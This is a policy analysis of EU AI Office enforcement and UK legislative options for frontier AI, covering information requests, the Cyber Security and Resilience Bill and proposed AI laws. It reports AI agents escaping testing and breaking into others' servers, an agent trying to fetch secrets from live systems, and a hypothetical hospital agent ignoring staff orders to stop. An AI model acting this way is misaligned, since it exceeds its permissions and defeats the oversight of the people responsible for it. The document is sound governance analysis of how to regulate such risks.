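The AI Office can search a company's European premises to investigate a chatbot but not to investigate the model it runs on. This gap may be narrower in practice, because the AI Office can use what it collects in an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act. Evidence from a lawful search about the chatbot could therefore probably support a case about the model.

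If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaches the Act, it can ask the office to act. The office then has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. Before taking a system off a national market, the office must notify the authority responsible for that market.

Christoph sees central enforcement of the Act's model rules as an advantage, because data protection enforcement has suffered from uneven resources and interpretations across 27 countries. But if the AI Office does nothing about a dangerous model, no national authority can enforce those rules in its place. In data protection, by contrast, Italy could act against ChatGPT in 2023 without waiting for anyone else.

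### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, who is well placed to know as a partner in a firm that represents GPAI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for all of them, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August.

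The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In a later interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 to the copyright requests alone, but Virkkunen's account suggests it is the total.

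The safety requests covered how companies protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether independent outsiders evaluate them. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The letters may be the AI Office's best source of information so far on the Chinese developers, since none of the leading ones has signed the Code of Practice.

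According to Mätzler, each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company can choose not to answer a "simple request" about an AI system. But for models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. Mondaq therefore seems right to describe the August requests as legally binding. A company that ignored one could still argue that the title misled it, so the Commission would be wise to drop the word "simple".

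### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins they had disclosed in July. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November.

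Some press reports in October called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

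In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

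That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of placing on the market, because when a model breaks into someone else's servers, nobody has supplied it to a customer there. Bloomberg's sources suggest a more promising argument, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI already had duties for that model, and the Commission would not need to argue that the escape brought the model within the Act.

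The companies might also object that the incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Their duties had applied for a year by that date, but a fine for earlier conduct would invite a legal challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if the breach continued after that date, for example if a company never corrected a faulty risk assessment.

Evidence is also a problem because OpenAI has deactivated the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so the AI Office may have to reconstruct what happened from the company's records. An evaluation would be more useful for testing whether models still on sale can do the same.

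### Dialogue first, or formal powers?

The Commission argues for starting with dialogue on the grounds that dialogue was already working. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code, and the AI Office had spent a year receiving information from them and discussing how to improve their risk assessments. Before August, the Commission told companies that it would continue this dialogue and might use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

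Others wanted firmer enforcement from the start. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had called for strong enforcement of AI rules. In May, Christoph suggested that the AI Office ask every signatory of the Code to show how it was keeping its commitments. Routine requests would expose gaps before companies began to treat those gaps as normal. He points to the DSA, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The early cases produced no fines in their first year, but Christoph argues that platforms started to take compliance more seriously. That is plausible, though he gives no measure of the change.

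Dialogue works well for resolving honest disagreements about testing methods, and the AI Office can learn things in conversation that a company's lawyers would remove from a written reply. It works less well when a company has something to hide. A formal request takes the AI Office little effort and makes a misleading answer punishable, so using both from the start seems better than waiting for dialogue to fail. The safety requests in August came close to this, since they went to about ten leading developers at once, apparently without accusing any of them of a breach.

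### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Checking the answers is harder than sending the questions. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If all of them worked only on the ten or so companies that received safety questions, there would be fewer than four per company. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. That is roughly four times the evaluation unit's staff, though the two figures may not count exactly the same jobs.

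The Commission can draw on outside experts. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing models. The scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the Commission can appoint its members to an evaluation without a separate selection procedure. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the summer's incidents. These experts can help the AI Office decide what to test, but they do not replace permanent staff who can spend months on one company's systems.

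Few people outside the developers can evaluate a frontier model well. Many of those who can are likely to have worked for a developer under contract, which the Commission must weigh when it judges their independence. It may struggle to find qualified evaluators if it applies the test strictly, but if it is too lenient, a developer that loses a case will have an obvious ground for appeal.

Virkkunen told interviewers that the models were becoming harder to assess, and that good evaluations needed expertise and time. The Commission therefore sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its August questions. External evaluation may be the only realistic way to get many models tested soon, but it leaves the AI Office relying on evaluators whom the developers choose and pay.

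The Omnibus expands the AI Office's work and requires the EU to give it "adequate resources". However, this requirement is subject to the normal budget procedure, and the Omnibus does not specify a headcount or a sum. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from a company that breaks the rules on AI systems. The Omnibus creates no equivalent for models, so the Commission has to pay for a long investigation of a frontier developer from its own budget.

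## What can the UK require without a frontier AI law?

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act's duties for frontier developers, or to the AI Office. In a March 2023 white paper, the government left AI to existing regulators in fields such as finance, medicines and communications. It asked them to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, but gave them no new powers. Most British rules that affect AI therefore bind the organisations that use it. They apply to a developer mainly when it sells to the British public or handles personal data.

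### What existing regulators can reach

Baroness Lloyd, in a written answer for the government, listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law among the rules that already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Regulated sectors have additional rules. A bank that uses a frontier model to handle customers' payments, for example, remains responsible to the financial regulators if the model fails.

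In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England consulted on guidance about cyber risk, including attacks by AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), the guidance would create no new rules, but it would affect how supervisors judge whether a bank's senior managers took reasonable steps to protect the bank. Managers who must answer for a failure have good reason to question their AI supplier, but they can get only what the supplier will agree to in a contract.

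Regulators can deal with a frontier developer directly when it launches a consumer product, as Meta did with a personal AI agent called Muse. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that on 16 November a forum of digital regulators told ministers it expected firms to approach them early, meet the rules before launch and reassess an agent when it changes. By 24 November, Meta had amended its consumer terms after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority. It had also agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

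The Financial Conduct Authority said its rules depend on what an agent does. An assistant that explains a household's spending might need no authorisation, but one that starts helping users apply for credit might make its provider a credit broker. An update could therefore bring a developer under financial regulation after launch.

The ICO probably has the most direct contact with frontier developers of any UK regulator. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that ten of the largest model developers promised data protection improvements after the ICO examined them. The ICO also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of AI agents. But its authority depends on personal data being involved, and it has no general power to hold back a model that could break into a hospital network.

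*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists ten gaps in the government's approach. One is the lack of any statutory power to gain access to a model. Others concern independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and controls on how developers train models and use them internally. A regulator whose powers depend on a product having users can do little about any of these, because they arise before the product has any.

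### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill adds

The bill that comes closest to changing this began as an update to a cyber security law, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. The regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines. Organisations in these sectors must secure the computer systems they depend on and report serious disruption to one of twelve regulators. These duties already apply to Google and Microsoft as cloud providers, regardless of which AI models they build.

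Presenting the Bill to Parliament, the government described the scope of the NIS Regulations as "precise" and said that it regulated "only where we must", according to Westminster Brief. The government's *Summary of the Bill* nevertheless describes several additions that could affect AI companies:

| Part of the Bill | What it would do | Possible effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Make larger data centres essential services, with Ofcom as their regulator | Security duties for UK sites that train or run models |
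| Managed service providers | Regulate medium and large companies that run other organisations' IT | Duties for a developer whose agents manage customers' systems under contract |
| Critical suppliers | Let regulators designate suppliers on which essential or digital services depend | Duties for a developer whose model such a service cannot do without |
| Powers of direction | Let ministers direct regulators or regulated organisations when a threat to national security is imminent | Orders to a developer that the regime already covers |
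| "Futureproofing" powers | Let ministers add sectors and duties through secondary legislation | A route to regulating AI services that become essential |

The data centre rules start at a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, according to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm. The Bill as introduced set the threshold at 10 megawatts for a site that a company runs only for itself. A site built to train frontier models would easily exceed both thresholds. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that a "data centre" includes the supporting electricity, cooling and security systems as well as the building. The operator must manage risks to that infrastructure, but it could comply fully while a customer trained a dangerous model inside.

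Designation as a critical supplier matters more for developers. The government's case for it rests on a cyberattack in June 2024 on a company that supplied pathology services to the NHS. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a supplier that meets four conditions:

- The supplier provides goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees.
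- It relies on network and information systems to provide them.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential or digital service.
- The disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on the day-to-day functioning of society.

Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity grid uses a model hosted by OpenAI to balance supply and demand. If a failure at OpenAI could black out a city, the energy regulator could plausibly designate OpenAI. If a hospital used the same model to draft letters, the health regulator would have a much weaker case for designation, since staff could write the letters themselves.

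QinetiQ, a defence technology company, notes that regulators may designate a supplier that serves only one regulated organisation, although the supplier can make representations and appeal. The duties of a designated supplier are mostly unsettled. Ministers plan to set specific duties in regulations, but they must first consult and then obtain Parliament's approval, according to the government's factsheet *Futureproofing* (2025).

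### The clause on AI agents

The Commons finished its main work on the Bill in June, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. He also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment, which the Lords agreed on 26 October.

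The new clause concerns incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, says it lets ministers gather information about such incidents (Miller, in *Cyber security*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it gives them broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. These accounts are compatible, because inspecting a company and testing its model are both ways of gathering information, but a power to investigate after an incident is much narrower than a power to examine any model at any time.

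Much of the amendment's effect will depend on rules that do not yet exist. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the amendment. The rules will have to specify which companies must cooperate, what access they must give and how an inspection would work.

The Bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of the NIS rules. For the developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €2 billion, compared with €1.5 billion under the AI Act. The government would still have to collect the money from a company that might have few assets in Britain.

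The clause's scope is unclear. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would catch, and Miller reports that the minister said he might have to write to her. One clear case would be a hospital's scheduling agent that deletes appointments to clear a backlog and carries on when staff tell it to stop. The Hugging Face break-in, which Miller says people widely see as the reason for the clause, is less certain. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the victim was an American platform that provides no essential service in the UK. If the clause applies only to incidents affecting services within the NIS regime, the same break-in would fall outside it.

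Miller himself objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", so a business that never monitored its agents might not have to report. The Bill's wording seems to cover such a business, because it can still lose control of an agent it never watched. Miller's objection about near misses is stronger. At HelmGuard, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the company's defences stopped it. Because the attempt failed, the Bill would let the company decide whether to report it. The government had promised in October to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

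The Bill had not become law by the end of November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), which reported on events of 30 November, said the government still planned to pass it. Even after Royal Assent, the final step in making an Act, ministers would need secondary legislation to bring into force their own powers of direction and the rules on data centres, critical suppliers and incident reporting. The futureproofing powers would take effect immediately, but they impose no duties until ministers use them.

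### Would the Bill regulate foreign developers?

Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers under the Bill. On that reading, Britain would gain powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. In its factsheet on the AI measures, the government describes them as narrow and denies that they amount to a general AI regime.

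Smith is right that the Bill can apply to companies based outside the UK. Travers Smith confirms that it covers data centres and the other newly regulated businesses that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. A supplier does not have to be British to be designated, so a Californian developer could qualify.

She seems to overstate how easily a model's developer could be designated a critical supplier. A customer's use of the model is not enough, because the regulator must also find that an incident at the developer could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. The conditions are especially hard to meet for developers of open-weight models. An energy company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is not affected if the developer's systems fail. A company that hosts the model for others would be easier to designate. In either case, the regulator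 would designate a company, and the model would have no separate legal status.

The government's description is fair for now, but the Bill could reach further without another Act. Ministers could add a new service to the regime if it became essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. Some AI services may well meet that test within a few years. As hospitals and utilities come to depend on the same few models, regulators could also designate more developers without any change in the rules.

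The powers are more firmly limited in the kinds of risk they can address. According to *Futureproofing*, they cannot be used to extend the regime to matters that do not concern network and information systems, or to create criminal offences. Ministers could use them to make a developer protect its servers and keep its service running, but could hardly use them to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The Bill therefore seems to give ministers potentially strong powers over a few foreign developers, but only for cyber security and operational failures.

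Smith also complains that Parliament had little chance to examine the AI clause. The dates in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) support her. The clause came too late for the Bill's third reading in the Commons on 16 June and the Lords committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. MPs debated it in November, but the promised regulations will get less detailed scrutiny, because Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them.

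Other critics think the whole Bill is too narrow. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes a proposal by Lord Birt for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend new sectors for regulation as threats emerged. The government rejected the proposal. A cyberattack that disrupted services at the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November strengthened Lord Birt's complaint that much of the economy is out of scope. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The Bill does not cover government departments, although it might cover a company that runs a department's IT.

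Fear of losing access to foreign models gives ministers a reason for restraint. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave that reason in December for not forcing developers to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other causes must explain some of the delays. The four-point gap between the UK and the EU is at best a rough guide to what the AI Act adds.

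### Takeovers and banks' suppliers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine takeovers and investments that might threaten national security, then impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it. AI is one of the sensitive sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. Such a deal is void if the buyer completes it without approval.

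The Act also covers assets such as intellectual property. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That technology has uses in AI, but ministers do not appear to have made a final order against a frontier developer. They have had few chances to, since most frontier developers are American and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before the Act existed. If a foreign company wanted to buy a British developer, ministers could approve the sale on condition that the developer's model parameters stayed in secure facilities in the UK. The Act gives them no power over how a developer trains or releases its models unless a deal is involved.

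The second route is financial regulation. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, demand information and investigate. As a last resort, they can restrict the supplier from serving those firms. The government cites this regime as a parallel for the new Bill's treatment of critical suppliers.

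The power suits cases where many banks rely on one model and a fault affects them all at once. However, the Treasury had designated nobody by January 2026, when the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. It is not known to have designated an AI developer for its models since. The EU moved faster under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), designating 19 technology suppliers in November 2025. These included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the UK designated the same cloud companies, regulators would gain some indirect influence over frontier models, because many banks get their models through those companies.

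## What would a UK frontier AI law contain?

In the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) reminded the government of that promise, but by early December 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill. The closest things to a draft are proposals from two parliamentary committees and a backbench MP. They agree that Britain needs legal limits on developers, but disagree on what those limits should be and who should enforce them.

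### Why there is no bill yet

The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, but named no bill. Around the start of 2025 it told a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult "shortly" and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The consultation had not appeared by September 2025, when City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* called the previous twelve months "a year of drift".

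Ministers' language had already changed by then. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The previous Conservative government had held a similar position. In January 2026 a speaker in the Lords complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill either, and Andy Burnham has not introduced one since replacing Keir Starmer as Prime Minister.

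The reasons for the delay have changed. LabourList blamed "competing priorities", which explains a year's delay but hardly two. In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said binding rules remained possible if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). Ministers also seem to have disagreed among themselves. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

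On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He put most of his hopes in an international agreement. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued that no single country could legislate for technology developed mainly in the United States and China, and that having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru). Unlike a shortage of parliamentary time, Reynolds's objection would apply in any year, so it is closer to rejecting the manifesto promise than to postponing it again.

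### "Guardrails for growth"

The most detailed plan for a law is the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It appeared five weeks after a hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, so the government cannot easily dismiss the report as the opposition's work.

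Its title reflects an argument that safeguards help growth because people will adopt AI only if they trust it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure corresponds to the top of the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The bottom would give roughly £120 billion. Neither figure shows how much of the gain depends on regulation.

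The committee makes a stronger case for intervening. Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to address ten gaps. The recommendations below are as reported in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

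| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits, using evidence from AISI |
| No legal power to gain access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators "meaningful access" |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one, and developers must substantiate their claims |
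| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No safety evidence before release | Mandatory assessments under independent scrutiny, repeated when a system changes materially |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a system | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
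| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to compensation or other remedies |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

Under the plan, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the developer sets its own risk tiers. Ministers would be accountable to Parliament for their decision, but they have no better scale for these risks than the Code's drafters had. If they chose a phrase such as "serious risk to the public", the regulator would have to decide what it meant for a particular model, and the developer would probably dispute that decision in court.

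The committee also thinks that no single approach will be enough. It proposes five that should work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misuse, and international cooperation leading to a convention. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, they could be prosecuted for misuse. The duty to prevent harm would hold the developer responsible for weak safeguards, and digital rights might give the patients a remedy. If the developer were abroad, British authorities might need another government's help to enforce any of this.

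Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, which here means by mid-January 2027. No formal reply appears to have been published yet, but Reynolds has already rejected compulsory independent testing, on which several of the recommendations depend.

### The human rights committee's bill

Two months earlier, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a different kind of AI bill. The committee of MPs and peers started with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions about them. Most of its concerns apply to existing AI systems, including those far less capable than frontier models, such as a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects women.

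*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. The committee wants everyone who designs, develops or uses AI to carry out due diligence on human rights risks, because existing law places too much of the burden on the organisations that use AI. The duties would be heavier for riskier systems and would vary with a company's place in the supply chain. Parliament would ban some uses altogether, and the committee's candidates include subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions and some uses of biometric data.

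Under the human rights committee's proposal, a single independent body would write codes of practice, monitor risks and impose sanctions (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The law would closely resemble the EU AI Act, with graded obligations, a list of prohibited uses and codes of practice. It would cover far more companies than the "handful" in Labour's manifesto, so it would probably take longer to draft and meet opposition from more industries. The government's two-month period to reply ended in mid-November, apparently without a reply.

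### The bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, drafted it. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system.

The bill defines "superintelligence" by the damage it could do, whereas people usually use the term to mean AI that greatly outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. As Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains, a system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in carrying out their functions.

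This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but it may unintentionally cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. For example, a narrow hacking tool that could disable the police's computers for a month would arguably make a human authority ineffective, and a court might well call that serious damage to national security. The definition also makes the ban hard to enforce in advance, since the strongest evidence that a system can defeat human authorities would come only after it had done so.

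The bill therefore relies heavily on letting ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could contribute materially to superintelligence. Large quantities of AI chips would be an obvious candidate, and certain training methods might be too. However, the same chips train models for drug discovery and weather forecasting, so a broad definition of precursors could put much ordinary AI research under state supervision. A narrow definition would leave developers free to work towards superintelligence using methods it didn't cover.

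More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted it would not get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

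A British ban would directly affect few developers, most obviously Google DeepMind. Its supporters know this, and the bill also calls on the UK to lead an international coalition for a global prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar law in the United States, where a ban would affect most of the leading companies.

Peers have tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government wants to pass. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the shutdown power that ministers refused to add. Officials said at the time that they were still exploring "further targeted interventions" for the most significant risks (Nation.Cymru's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

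| | Business committee | Human rights committee | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Designated high-risk systems | AI generally, with heavier duties for higher risks | Superintelligent systems and their precursors |
| Main control | Duties on developers, with a power to pause or prohibit | Due diligence, some bans and possible approval before release | A complete ban |
| Enforced by | A new regulator, separate from AISI | A new oversight body for all AI | The government, with powers over precursors |

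### A duty of care or a licence?

British law already uses both models. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers have a general duty to protect their staff, and inspectors intervene when they fail. But a pharmaceutical company needs authorisation before it can sell a new medicine. The duty to prevent harm proposed by the business committee follows the first model. The human rights committee leans towards the second, because under its proposals high-risk systems could need approval before release (Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026)).

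If a developer wants to release a model before the regulator has finished examining it, a licensing system would make the developer wait. Under the business committee's plan, the developer could apparently release the model after completing the required assessment, unless the regulator found enough evidence to delay the release. A regulator short of staff would therefore hold up safe models under licensing, but let dangerous ones through under the committee's plan.

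Supporters of a duty can point out that nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a frontier model is safe. A licensing body would have to approve models without such tests, and its approval might reassure the public more than the evidence justified. A duty leaves responsibility with the company that knows the model best, and it can apply to dangers Parliament did not foresee. Darren Jones, then a senior minister, said in May 2026 that Britain was good at legislating for outcomes, such as products not harming children, while the EU tried to predict problems and ended up blocking innovation (LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026)).

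The case for a licence depends on harms that no penalty can repair. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a large fine afterwards achieves little, and the developer may not have the money to compensate the victims. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the company before anyone is exposed to the risk. The idea seems popular. City AM reported YouGov polling that found 90% of respondents supported approval before companies train frontier models. Support might fall if the question mentioned that Britain could get those models later or not at all.

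Licensing makes the most sense for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release, but a British licence would have the least effect on them. A Chinese developer could publish its model on a foreign website without a licence, and people in Britain could download it. The licence would mainly restrain companies with staff or sales in the UK, many of which keep their best models closed.

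Reynolds's worry about losing access to models is also a much stronger argument against licensing than against other duties. A developer might not release a model in Britain if approval took six months, but it would have little reason to give up the British market to avoid filing an incident report. A law could require assessments and reports from every frontier developer and reserve prior approval for a few kinds of release. Britain would then lose less access to models than under general licensing, provided that ministers didn't keep adding to the releases that need approval.

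### A fixed threshold or a list of designated models?

Any frontier AI law has to specify which models it covers. Parliament could follow the EU and set a numerical threshold in the statute, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers could then check whether their models were covered without legal advice, and ministers could not quietly exempt a favoured company. However, the EU's experience shows that a threshold can be out of date before enforcement begins.

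The business committee prefers designation, in which someone decides that a particular system is high-risk. This avoids the errors of a fixed numerical threshold, but a British regulator would have the same trouble as the Commission in finding models that nobody has to report. Developers also have an interest in not disclosing models that might qualify.

Designation is also more open to political pressure than a numerical threshold, which applies to everyone automatically. If the Business Secretary names an American company's model as high-risk, the company will complain to Washington and may ask a British court to review the decision. One way to reduce this pressure would be to let the regulator designate models under criteria set by Parliament, much as regulators would choose critical suppliers under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

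The two methods work better together. The law could require developers above a low compute threshold only to notify the regulator, which could then select the models that need close attention. The regulator would also need the power to question developers below the threshold.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with power to set and enforce safety standards. AISI already employs some of the few people who can test frontier models. A new regulator would take years to build similar expertise and would have to recruit many of its staff from AISI or from the companies it regulated.

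The government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body, as ControlAI says. This would give AISI a legal existence that a minister could not end with a reorganisation, but it need not include any power over companies. The government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow safety bill but opposes making AISI a regulator. The paper would instead make AISI an independent technical body that develops the science of evaluation, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments of developers. The business committee also wants to keep testing separate from enforcement. A company is more likely to show its early research to scientists who cannot punish it, because its lawyers would want to check every document before it went to anyone who could.

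This argument depends on companies continuing to cooperate. According to Nation.Cymru, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. But by October, AISI again had early access to major American models (ITPro). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) writes that AISI keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while following a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

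Separating AISI from the regulator may also protect AISI's relationship with developers less than supporters hope. Under the committee's plan, the regulator would depend on AISI's technical evidence, so a developer that expected AISI to share its findings would be as cautious with AISI as with the regulator. A law could forbid AISI to pass on what companies tell it voluntarily. But if AISI then discovered that a model could help make a biological weapon, it could not tell the regulator, which would have the power to stop the release. Any such law would therefore need an exception for serious danger, and that exception might still make companies wary of sharing information.

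On balance, the committee's arrangement seems better, mainly because a regulator that could demand access itself would not need AISI to stay on good terms with developers. It would also cost more, since Britain would have to staff two expert bodies.

### What belongs in the Act?

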